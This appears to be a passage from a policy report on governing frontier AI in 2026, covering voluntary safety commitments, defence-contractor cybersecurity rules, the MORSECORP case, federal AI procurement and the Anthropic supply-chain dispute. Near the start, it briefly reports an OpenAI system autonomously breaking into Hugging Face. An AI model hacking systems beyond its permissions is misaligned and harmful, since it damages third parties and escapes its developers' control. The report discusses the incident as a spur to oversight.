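This is a change from the start of the year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that when developers gave assessors non-public information, they usually did so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and that developers could strongly influence the scope and timing of assessments and what was published. The autumn agreements reduce that control over publication, especially at Anthropic. But the comparison with bank examiners is limited, because a bank cannot choose its examiners, and an examiner who finds a serious problem works for an authority that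 can order the bank to fix it. METR can publish a critical report, but any response is up to the company, its customers or a legislature.

### Other reasons to act

OpenAI and Anthropic had many reasons besides their promises to be careful in autumn 2026, including a series of security incidents. The most important was a hack in which an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball says this hack set off the latest push for safety. He also cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. Executives had wanted faster model testing, and the testing lacked proper security checks. The hack happened even though OpenAI had promised in 2023 to red-team its models for hacking abilities and, by Wang and colleagues' count, had done so across every type of risk that the commitment listed.

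The hack also led to a class-action lawsuit in a California court. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke a state law on computer access, and argue that it is no defence that the system acted autonomously. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company in that position has good reason to show investors that it controls its models.

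Developers also faced pressure from employees and politicians. In July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help with a plan to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, published on 3 September 2026, called the recent incidents "a warning shot". California already required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so by the time OpenAI shelved its model, breaking its framework could have had legal consequences.

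No one can fully separate these causes, but the timing helps a little. If the Seoul commitments had been the main cause of the restraint in autumn 2026, one would expect more restraint in 2024 and 2025, and from more signatories. Most of the costly acts came after the incidents, from two companies with a great deal to lose. The accord may have contributed to the agreements with assessors, since both companies announced them within two months of promising to hire an auditor. It cannot explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because that news came out the day before the signing, though the companies may already have been discussing the text.

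The written standards probably still mattered. An employee who wants to stop a release has a stronger case if the company has already said which tests a model must pass, and journalists and lawmakers can hold a company to a written standard more easily than to a general intention. So a standard may have little effect for years and then shape how a company responds to pressure. That would fit the pipeline case, where TSA's existing recommendations became the first list of things to check after the Colonial attack created pressure to act.

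### Whether voluntary commitments delay laws

The main arguments for self-regulation are speed and expertise. Zuckerberg got the idea for the accord from a conversation at a state dinner, and the companies signed it about a week later. By comparison, the TSA had still not finished its permanent pipeline rule more than a year and a half after proposing it. AI also changes faster than pipelines, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force on AI. Wang and colleagues criticise the 2023 commitments but accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and use a single approach across countries with different laws.

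*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation. It also notes that the accord leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The argument that outsiders lack the expertise to examine AI models is weaker than it was. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Developers do know their own systems best, but six METR employees now have nearly the same access as Anthropic's staff. The main obstacle for outsiders with the necessary skills is that they have no right of access.

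Critics worry that promises take the place of laws. Mingyan Liu's *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published by the Federation of American Scientists four weeks before the accord, discusses a June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new models. Liu grants that soft law, meaning rules without legal force, is quick to write and easy to adapt. But she argues that it was never meant to be permanent, and that treating it as permanent leads to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made a related objection to the accord itself. He thinks only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions.

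Events since 2023 partly support the critics. The first signatories presented their commitments as a bridge to regulation, but three years later the federal government responded to much more serious incidents with another voluntary document. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology's growth. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation that the president opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked.

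The promises did not necessarily cause the deadlock. Congress failed to pass mandatory cybersecurity standards in 2012 because business groups opposed them, even though no such accord existed then. Voluntary commitments can also give legislators a text to start from. According to the 2026 accord, it may make sense to turn its four steps into law over time, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the White House commitments among the existing building blocks for a federal system. OpenAI has an interest in a law based on promises it helped write and says it already keeps. Legislators who used these commitments would still have to give someone outside the company the power to check compliance and penalise breaches, which none of the three rounds did.

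## Cybersecurity requirements for US government suppliers

A large customer can write the power to check compliance and penalise breaches into its contracts. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has tried to do this with NIST Special Publication 800-171 (SP 800-171), a list of 110 security requirements for companies that hold sensitive government information. NIST cannot make anyone follow the list, but since the end of 2017 companies have had to follow it to do defence work that involves such information. The department then spent years trying to find out whether its suppliers were complying, and in July 2026 it suspended its plan to have outsiders check.

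### From guidance to contract term

The requirements go back to an executive order that President Obama issued on 4 November 2010. It created a government-wide category called controlled unclassified information, for material that is not secret but that the government still has to protect, such as technical drawings of military equipment. Contractors keep much of this material on their own computers. In 2015 NIST published SP 800-171, which sets out how they should protect it.

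Unlike the Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171 sets a minimum, so a company that leaves out two-factor login does not meet it.

The Defense Department made the list binding through a standard contract term, DFARS clause 252.204-7012. The clause requires contractors that hold controlled information to implement SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents, and it gave them until the end of 2017 to comply. Contractors must also impose the clause on subcontractors that handle the same information. A company that signed such a contract was promising to meet the requirements. For the next eight years, the government largely relied on contractors' word that they had done so, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

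### What auditors found

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) examined whether contractors kept those promises. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with defence contracts worth $1 million or more. They excluded 17 because the contract had expired or the company held no controlled information on its own network. They found deficiencies at all of the other nine, including missing two-factor login, weak passwords, unrepaired vulnerabilities and unprotected information on removable drives. They also revisited a tenth contractor to follow up on weaknesses found in an earlier audit.

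The department was also at fault because its contracting offices had no process for checking a supplier's security before or after awarding a contract. They did not always know which contracts involved controlled information, so they could not have drawn up a reliable list of suppliers to check. The auditors recommended checks before every award and at least once a year after that.

The auditors also wanted contractors to use passwords of at least 15 characters. The office of the department's chief information officer replied that federal rules on controlled information prohibited the department from requiring this. The auditors thought the same rules allowed stricter requirements where the department had good reason for them. If the office was right, the standard had become the most the department could require of contractors, as well as the least.

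In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, CSIS reports. Auditors had also found problems at all nine companies from the 2019 sample. Neither sample represents defence contractors in general, so these results cannot be used to estimate the overall compliance rate. A company violates the contract if it misses even one of 110 requirements, so the number of violators does not show whether they had small security gaps or largely unprotected networks.

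### Scores and the MORSECORP case

Since late 2020, the US Department of Defense has required contractors to calculate a cybersecurity score and enter it in a government database. A company starts with 110 points. For each missing security control, it subtracts five points if the gap could let an attacker seriously damage the network or steal defence information, three if the gap has a specific and limited effect on security, and one if the effect is minor or indirect. The possible deductions total 313 points, so a company with no controls would score −203.

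In January 2021 MORSECORP, an Army and Air Force contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110, which meant it failed to meet at most six requirements. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The consultant found that the company failed to meet 78% of the 110 requirements, or about 86 of them, The Record reported.

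MORSECORP left the score of 104 in the database for almost another year. It corrected the entry in June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena about its security. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case, and admitted that it had also used an outside email provider without making sure the provider met the department's security requirements.

The case began with a whistleblower's lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law that penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for public money. A contractor may be making such a claim if it sends an invoice while hiding its failure to meet the contract's security terms. A court can order the contractor to pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The loss can be hard to calculate in a security case because the government usually received the goods or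 services it paid for. That uncertainty gives both sides a reason to settle.

The Act also rewards people who report fraud. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000, or about 18%. Employees can see problems in a company's network that customers cannot, and the reward gives them a reason to report them. They can sue even if the company has not been hacked. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* notes that nothing in the settlement indicates a breach of MORSECORP's systems.

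The Justice Department set up an initiative for cases like this in 2021. MORSECORP's settlement was the ninth, and the third to concern SP 800-171, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The two largest of the nine were for about $11 million each, so all nine together came to less than $100 million. In one of those two, the health insurer Centene and its subsidiary Health Net paid $11,253,400 in February 2025 over a different set of NIST controls, while denying the allegations, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP Over Cybersecurity Program*.

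Nine settlements in about four years is few compared with the more than 12,000 contractors that have large defence contracts. A contractor that inflates its score will probably not be caught unless an insider reports it. But a company that is caught can lose far more than it saved, and its executives cannot easily know which employee might sue.

### The certification programme

In 2019 the department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require companies to have their security certified before competing for defence work. For most contractors with controlled information, CMMC was a way to check compliance with the existing requirements of SP 800-171.

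The first version of the programme had five levels. Companies complained about its cost and complexity, and the department suspended the pilot and began rewriting the rules. The revised version, completed in October 2024, has three levels and allows more companies to assess themselves. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026), an article on government procurement, says industry pressure narrowed the programme and slowed it for years.

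Level 1 covers contractors that hold only ordinary non-public information about their contracts, and requires them to meet 15 basic requirements and assess themselves every year. Level 2 covers contractors that hold controlled information and includes all 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Level 3 adds 24 more for a small group of contractors with especially valuable information, and government assessors check compliance, according to Mondaq's *Finally the CMMC Final Rule*.

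The department planned to introduce these requirements in four phases:

| Phase | Planned start | Main new requirement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| II | 10 November 2026 | Third-party assessment for many Level 2 contracts | Suspended |
| III | November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Suspended |
| IV | November 2028 | CMMC in all contracts within its scope | Suspended |

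In Phase II, the important step, an assessor would have read the company's policies and technical records, interviewed staff and tested selected safeguards. Certificates would generally have lasted three years, and a company without one could not have won a contract that required it.

On 13 July 2026, four months before Phase II was due to start, the Department of War suspended Phase II and all later milestones and set up a task force to review the programme. Contracting offices had to remove the requirement for outside assessment from active contracts and requests for bids, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). The 110 requirements still apply. The department tells Level 2 contractors to assess themselves every three years and confirm each year that they still comply. It also carries out a limited number of assessments itself.

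### Costs and the shortage of assessors

Officials said the main reason for the suspension was the burden on small businesses. The department estimated that a first Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, according to CSIS. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessors, and the rest would cover preparing evidence and taking part. The estimate leaves out the security controls themselves, on the grounds that contractors should have had them since 2017. The Small Business Administration put the total at up to about $594,000.

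Much of the difference between these estimates is the cost of doing what the companies had already promised. A contractor that had all 110 controls would mainly have had to pay to prove it, while one like MORSECORP would have had to buy new systems, encrypt its data and perhaps hire security staff. So a company's complaint that certification is ruinously expensive may be evidence that its self-assessment was wrong.

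After the suspension, the department asked companies for their views, and more than half of those that replied supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). *CMMC Pause*, by Hive Systems, a security company that sells CMMC services, describes news reports about the department's internal summaries of 997 replies. Companies often mentioned software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some also mentioned outside assessors' fees, but many of the other costs come from requirements the department has left in place.

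Small firms have some complaints that honest compliance would not solve. The department expected most small firms to need only Level 1, but large contractors often demand Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work involves no controlled information, in case they later need to share some with them. A newcomer may also have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can bid for its first contract, while an established supplier already has both. Contractors on fixed-price contracts have to recover the cost through future bids. CSIS suggests government loans or grants, which some states already offer, and limits on how widely large contractors impose Level 2.

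There were also too few assessors. By late 2025 the programme had 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the department needed thousands of organisations rather than about 100. SecurityWeek reported that officials cited the shortage when they announced the suspension. The department could have issued waivers to contractors that could not find an assessor, but according to CSIS, GAO had warned that relying on waivers would defeat the programme's main purpose. The suspension may make the shortage worse, because firms have little reason to train assessors for a requirement that may never take effect.

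### Self-attestation and outside assessment

Contractors' self-assessed scores reached a record high in the summer of 2026, according to *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026). Some of the rise may be real, because companies that expected an assessor in November had good reason to fix their networks. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that, in a survey by the consulting firm CyberSheath, only two-thirds of the contractors that submitted scores in 2026 were very or extremely confident that the scores were accurate. The median contractor thought it was 70% ready for a certification review. CyberSheath sells compliance help, so it benefits from such doubts, but contractors have little reason to understate their own readiness.

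The Cyber AB told the department that self-assessment had failed in the defence industry and that nothing could replace outside verification. It accredits the assessors, so it has an interest in making this case. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, had also called independent audits a "fundamental necessity" for making contractors carry out the clause. MITRE's support is more persuasive because it is a contractor that would itself have to pass such assessments.

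The best evidence for outside assessment is still the gap between what contractors claimed and what outsiders found. MORSECORP's consultant scored the company 246 points lower than it had scored itself, and the inspector general's auditors found deficiencies at every contractor in both samples. MORSECORP's gap became public through a fraud case, so it is probably much larger than usual. There is no comparable evidence that certified companies suffer fewer successful attacks, because the department suspended Phase II before certification could spread across the industry.

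Certification also has limits, because an assessor sees a network at one moment and a company can neglect it for the next three years. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said in September that CMMC should depend less on such assessments, SC Media reported. Continuous checking might well be better, but for now the department has gone back to relying mainly on contractors' own assessments, which also last three years. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* argues that the risk of a False Claims Act case may even grow now that a company's own statement is the main check.

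### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, is a security programme that became a lasting condition of selling cloud services to federal agencies. It began in 2011 as guidance from the White House budget office on how agencies should approve these services. It gave them a common set of security requirements, so that each agency did not have to analyse the same service from scratch.

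Tillipman writes that FedRAMP quickly became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Congress wrote the programme into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act in December 2022, 11 years after the guidance. She expects the government's voluntary reviews of frontier AI models to become contract terms in a similar way.

FedRAMP had some advantages over CMMC. It saved work for the agencies that had to use it, which gave them a reason to keep it. A cloud provider can also use one approval to sell the same service to many agencies, while a small machine shop may have to recover the cost of its CMMC certificate from one or two contracts.

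FedRAMP's requirements also reach companies that do not sell to the government. The Defense Department's contract terms required MORSECORP to use an email provider with security equivalent to one of FedRAMP's standard levels. A provider that wanted MORSECORP's business therefore had to meet a federal security standard, even if MORSECORP was its only customer with a government contract. Such terms explain why providers adopt FedRAMP's requirements, but Tillipman offers no evidence on whether doing so made their services more secure.

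### When a buyer can enforce a standard

The Defense Department had several advantages that the governments behind the AI safety commitments lacked. Many of its suppliers could not easily replace it with another customer. Tillipman observes that contractors lobby and sue over the government's terms but rarely walk away. SP 800-171 was also specific enough that an outsider could disprove a claim of compliance. It is much harder to disprove a company's claim that it "uses" the Cybersecurity Framework. And the False Claims Act already provided penalties for false claims and rewards for insiders who reported them, so the department did not have to wait for Congress to create them.

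The department has not managed to make an independent check a general condition of sale. That would take enough assessors, at a price small suppliers can afford, and a buyer willing to turn uncertified suppliers away. The department wants secure suppliers, but in July 2026 it gave priority to having more suppliers and faster deliveries. The Transportation Security Administration does not face this conflict when it inspects pipelines, because it does not depend on their operators the way the department depends on its suppliers for weapons.

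Progress was also slow. The deadline for meeting SP 800-171 came seven years after the 2010 order, and the department started collecting scores three years after that. Self-assessment under CMMC became a condition of winning contracts in November 2025, 15 years after the order. According to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), the task force outlined possible next steps in late October 2026, including clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work companies had done under other security standards, and a narrower version of Phase II. The department had not approved any of them or set a new date for outside assessments.

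## The US government as a buyer of frontier AI

US agencies buy frontier AI models, so they could refuse to buy from a developer that does not let officials test its models for dangerous abilities. No general rule requires them to do so yet. As of late 2026, the government's pre-release testing of frontier models is voluntary, and its binding AI contract terms mostly concern political bias, government data and the right to use a model for any lawful purpose.

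### From voluntary testing to a condition of sale

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes three ways voluntary testing could become a condition of doing business with the federal government: a statute, executive purchasing policy, and informal terms in individual contracts.

Congress has used purchasing law to influence the wider market before. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, and other large customers started asking for the same documents. Building one accessible product was cheaper than maintaining a separate version for the government, so the law also changed what private customers bought.

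The president can do something similar without Congress. After the president signs an executive order, the White House budget office tells agencies how to apply it to their purchases, and the agencies write those instructions into contracts. Agencies can use a "deviation" to change the purchasing rules for a whole class of contracts before formal rulemaking is complete.

An agency can set informal terms without a general rule. It can favour tested models in a single request for bids, or a contracting officer can consider testing when judging whether a company is fit to do the work. Outsiders may then see only fragments of the policy, spread over thousands of contracts.

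An agency can make testing a minimum condition or a scoring advantage. Suppose two developers bid to supply a model that looks for flaws in the agency's software, and only one has let the government test its model. Under a minimum condition, the other developer cannot win at any price. If testing only earns extra points, the untested model can still win if it is enough better or cheaper to make up the difference. Tillipman argues that a scoring advantage often has more influence at first, because companies adapt to it before anyone announces a mandate, and that agencies may later turn it into a minimum. FedRAMP went from guidance to law, but the suspension of outside assessments under CMMC shows that the process can stall.

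Agency buyers also have a practical reason to rely on central testing, since few can judge a frontier model's hacking ability themselves and none wants to have chosen a model that causes a serious incident. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, a platform through which federal agencies test and adopt AI.

Federal contract terms can also affect a developer that has no federal contract. Under a flow-down clause, a consulting firm whose software runs on a developer's model would have to pass the agency's terms on to that developer. Even without such a clause, a firm that certifies its compliance could face a False Claims Act case if its AI supplier's conduct makes that certification false, so it has good reason to demand the same terms. The developer's purely commercial sales stay outside these rules, but it may find it easier to treat all its customers alike.

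### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Its testing provisions concern "advanced cyber capabilities", mainly a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. They do not cover other dangers that developers' safety frameworks address, such as help with biological weapons.

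The order requires officials to build a classified test of these capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. Under a separate voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the 30 days come before release to these partners, so the government would see a model well before the public did.

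The testing section includes a disclaimer that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models, so a developer can refuse to take part without breaking the order. A developer that does take part cannot use the order to challenge a decision in court, because the order gives companies no enforceable rights.

An earlier draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House cancelled the draft's signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Twelve days later, Trump signed the version with 30 days.

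OpenAI quickly said it would comply, and Anthropic praised the order. Tillipman gives several reasons why companies would welcome it: they could help write the terms, agreeing to a voluntary scheme strengthens their case against a mandatory one, and they want to sell more to the government. In July, officials and companies were negotiating benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models at home and abroad (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*).

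The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies met officials in Washington to review the framework. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

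### The case for publishing the criteria

The day before the CBS report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked the president to release the framework. The groups ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that he might have to withhold parts for security reasons, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantaged smaller and open-source developers.

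Secrecy would also make the framework a poor contract requirement. A defence supplier, an auditor or a whistleblower can check the supplier's network against the 110 published requirements of SP 800-171, but a developer cannot check for itself whether its model meets a classified threshold. Tillipman adds that a company that loses a contract may be able to challenge the published terms of the competition but not necessarily the classified test behind them.

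Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them, and published attack methods could help criminals. But the government can keep its test questions secret and still publish the threshold. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that US export rules have for decades stated which encryption key lengths and computer speeds they cover, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. It proposes doing the same for AI, along with a time limit on reviews, written reasons and a right of appeal.

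Another weakness is that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. She proposes using federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE, as independent assessors. These centres do not depend on developers for money, and many already have secure facilities. Agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would take time, though, and 30 days is already short.

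### Export controls and the summer's releases

The government can also put pressure on developers by means other than purchasing. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that in June 2026 it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic on stronger security before the models became available again. De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days.

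OpenAI worked closely with the government before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July. De Mooy describes a two-week restricted rollout and a list of roughly 100 approved organisations, with no published rules for getting onto it. Later that month, while the framework was still unfinished, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

Tillipman argues that procurement compels developers to follow the voluntary framework. The summer's events make this harder to establish, because an export order can interrupt a developer's business with everyone, while losing federal contracts ends only its sales to the government and perhaps to some government contractors. De Mooy thinks the developers probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. If so, their cooperation is weak evidence of how much they care about federal sales.

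### CAISI's tests

The government was testing frontier models long before the order, under its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and that it had renegotiated the two original agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI reported more than 40 completed assessments, including some of unreleased models. The number alone does not show what CAISI found, or whether a developer changed or delayed a model as a result.

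About a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. Testing continued internally. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta was not yet part of the programme and that the White House publicly urged it to join.

By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A buyer can rely on a central test only if it trusts the tester. If the White House can influence the tests, buyers may suspect that a result was meant to punish a company in a dispute with the president or to favour an ally.

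Tillipman would have CAISI publish standards, accredited outside assessors do much of the testing, and the NSA contribute classified information about threats. She acknowledges that CAISI lacks the money and legal backing for this, and thinks Congress should provide both.

### Contract terms on bias and data

The Trump administration has already turned one AI policy into binding contract terms. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", led the White House budget office to issue a memo on "unbiased AI principles". The Energy Department then told its contracting officers to put a matching clause in the relevant contracts. The clause applies to subcontractors at every level, and a company that breaks it may lose its contract.

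The department also calls compliance "material" to winning a contract and getting paid. The False Claims Act punishes false statements only if they are material to a payment, so a developer that falsely certified its model as unbiased could in principle face the same kind of case as MORSECORP. That case would be much harder to prove, because people disagree about what counts as political bias but can usually agree on whether a network has two-factor login.

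A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, goes further for defence and intelligence agencies. It directs them to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts where the company is only a subcontractor.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has written a broader clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". A second draft in June dropped this, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had objections, Will reported in August in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully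 calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

GSA issued the final text as a deviation, effective from 19 October. It changed several of the terms that companies had criticised:

| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Contractors had to follow "unbiased AI principles" | Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively |
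| Flow-down | Applied to suppliers according to their role, including a model's developer | Applies to suppliers that handle government data |
| Suspension | Government could suspend a model until the contractor fixed performance problems | Government can suspend a model at any time |

Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June version of the clause would have applied to developers that were not party to the main contract. The final version still applies to some of them. A developer that processes an agency's questions on its own servers seems to be covered, but one whose model runs entirely on a contractor's computers may not be. The clause does not apply when a contractor uses AI only for its own internal work, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

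Some of the final terms concern safety. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a contractor must tell the government within seven days of any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, and that the government may run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness. A developer that loosened its safeguards without saying so could therefore break a contract, or cause a customer to break one. But the clause as Will describes it sets no minimum level of safety, so a contractor whose model has weak guardrails from the start has nothing to report unless they get weaker.

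The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that contractors must report material violations within 72 hours, and that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. A contractor shows compliance through flow-down terms, statements from its subcontractors and records of how it vetted those subcontractors. Much of the evidence will therefore be self-attestation, the method that failed at MORSECORP. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with public comment, but has not set a date.

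### The Anthropic supply chain dispute

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

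Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March he formally declared that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

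The restrictions also stopped defence contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work. The administration separately ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, though by June a court had temporarily blocked that order.

The Pentagon understandably objected to Anthropic's terms, because a military that depends on a model does not want its supplier deciding which lawful operations the model may support. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion on appeal, found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). However, the Pentagon could have addressed this fear by buying a different model. Designating Anthropic a supply chain risk also limited what other companies could buy from it.

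The Pentagon used two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August, a federal judge in California concluded that Anthropic's products did not meaningfully threaten national security and ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

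Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

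CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. If the ruling stands, a developer that refuses a contract term may be designated a supply chain risk as well as lose the contract.

In this dispute, the Pentagon used its power as a buyer against a voluntary standard. It penalised Anthropic for keeping limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that the company had set for itself. A developer with no such limits would have had nothing to give up. Anthropic did not drop its limits under the pressure, but Tillipman notes that every other frontier developer saw the consequences of refusing.

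### The limits of federal buying power

Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because federal sales are probably a small part of a large developer's business. A $200 million contract would be vital to most defence suppliers, but it is tiny next to what AI developers plan to spend on data centres. A developer is therefore more likely to write a report or set up a separate government product to meet a contract term than to delay its most profitable model. It would lose more revenue by refusing if contractors dropped it too, and some may stop using its models entirely rather than run one AI system for Pentagon work and another for everything else.

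The government also depends on a small number of suppliers. It can choose among thousands of defence contractors, but only five companies had testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Even after calling Claude a significant risk, the Pentagon allowed up to six months to remove it, which suggests that replacing it was difficult. If most leading models failed a strict government safety test, agencies would have to lower the standard or do without those models. The Pentagon faced a similar choice over uncertified suppliers when it suspended CMMC's outside assessments.

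The government's other dealings with Anthropic also show this dependence. Officials invited Anthropic to review the testing framework in August, while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court. Anthropic and other companies signed the Joint Commitment with Trump four days after the appeals court upheld the designation.

Federal AI standards can also change with the president. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for measures against algorithmic discrimination. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists that order as defunct, and less than three years after it was issued, agencies were writing contract terms based on an order against "woke AI". A developer that expects the next administration to reverse a requirement has little reason to rebuild its models around it.

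Tillipman argues, by contrast, that federal risk frameworks outlast the administrations that create them. FedRAMP did, but it dealt with a problem that both parties recognised. Testing models for hacking ability could also last, because any president will want to know whether a new model can break into government networks. Terms about political bias seem much less likely to survive a change of party.

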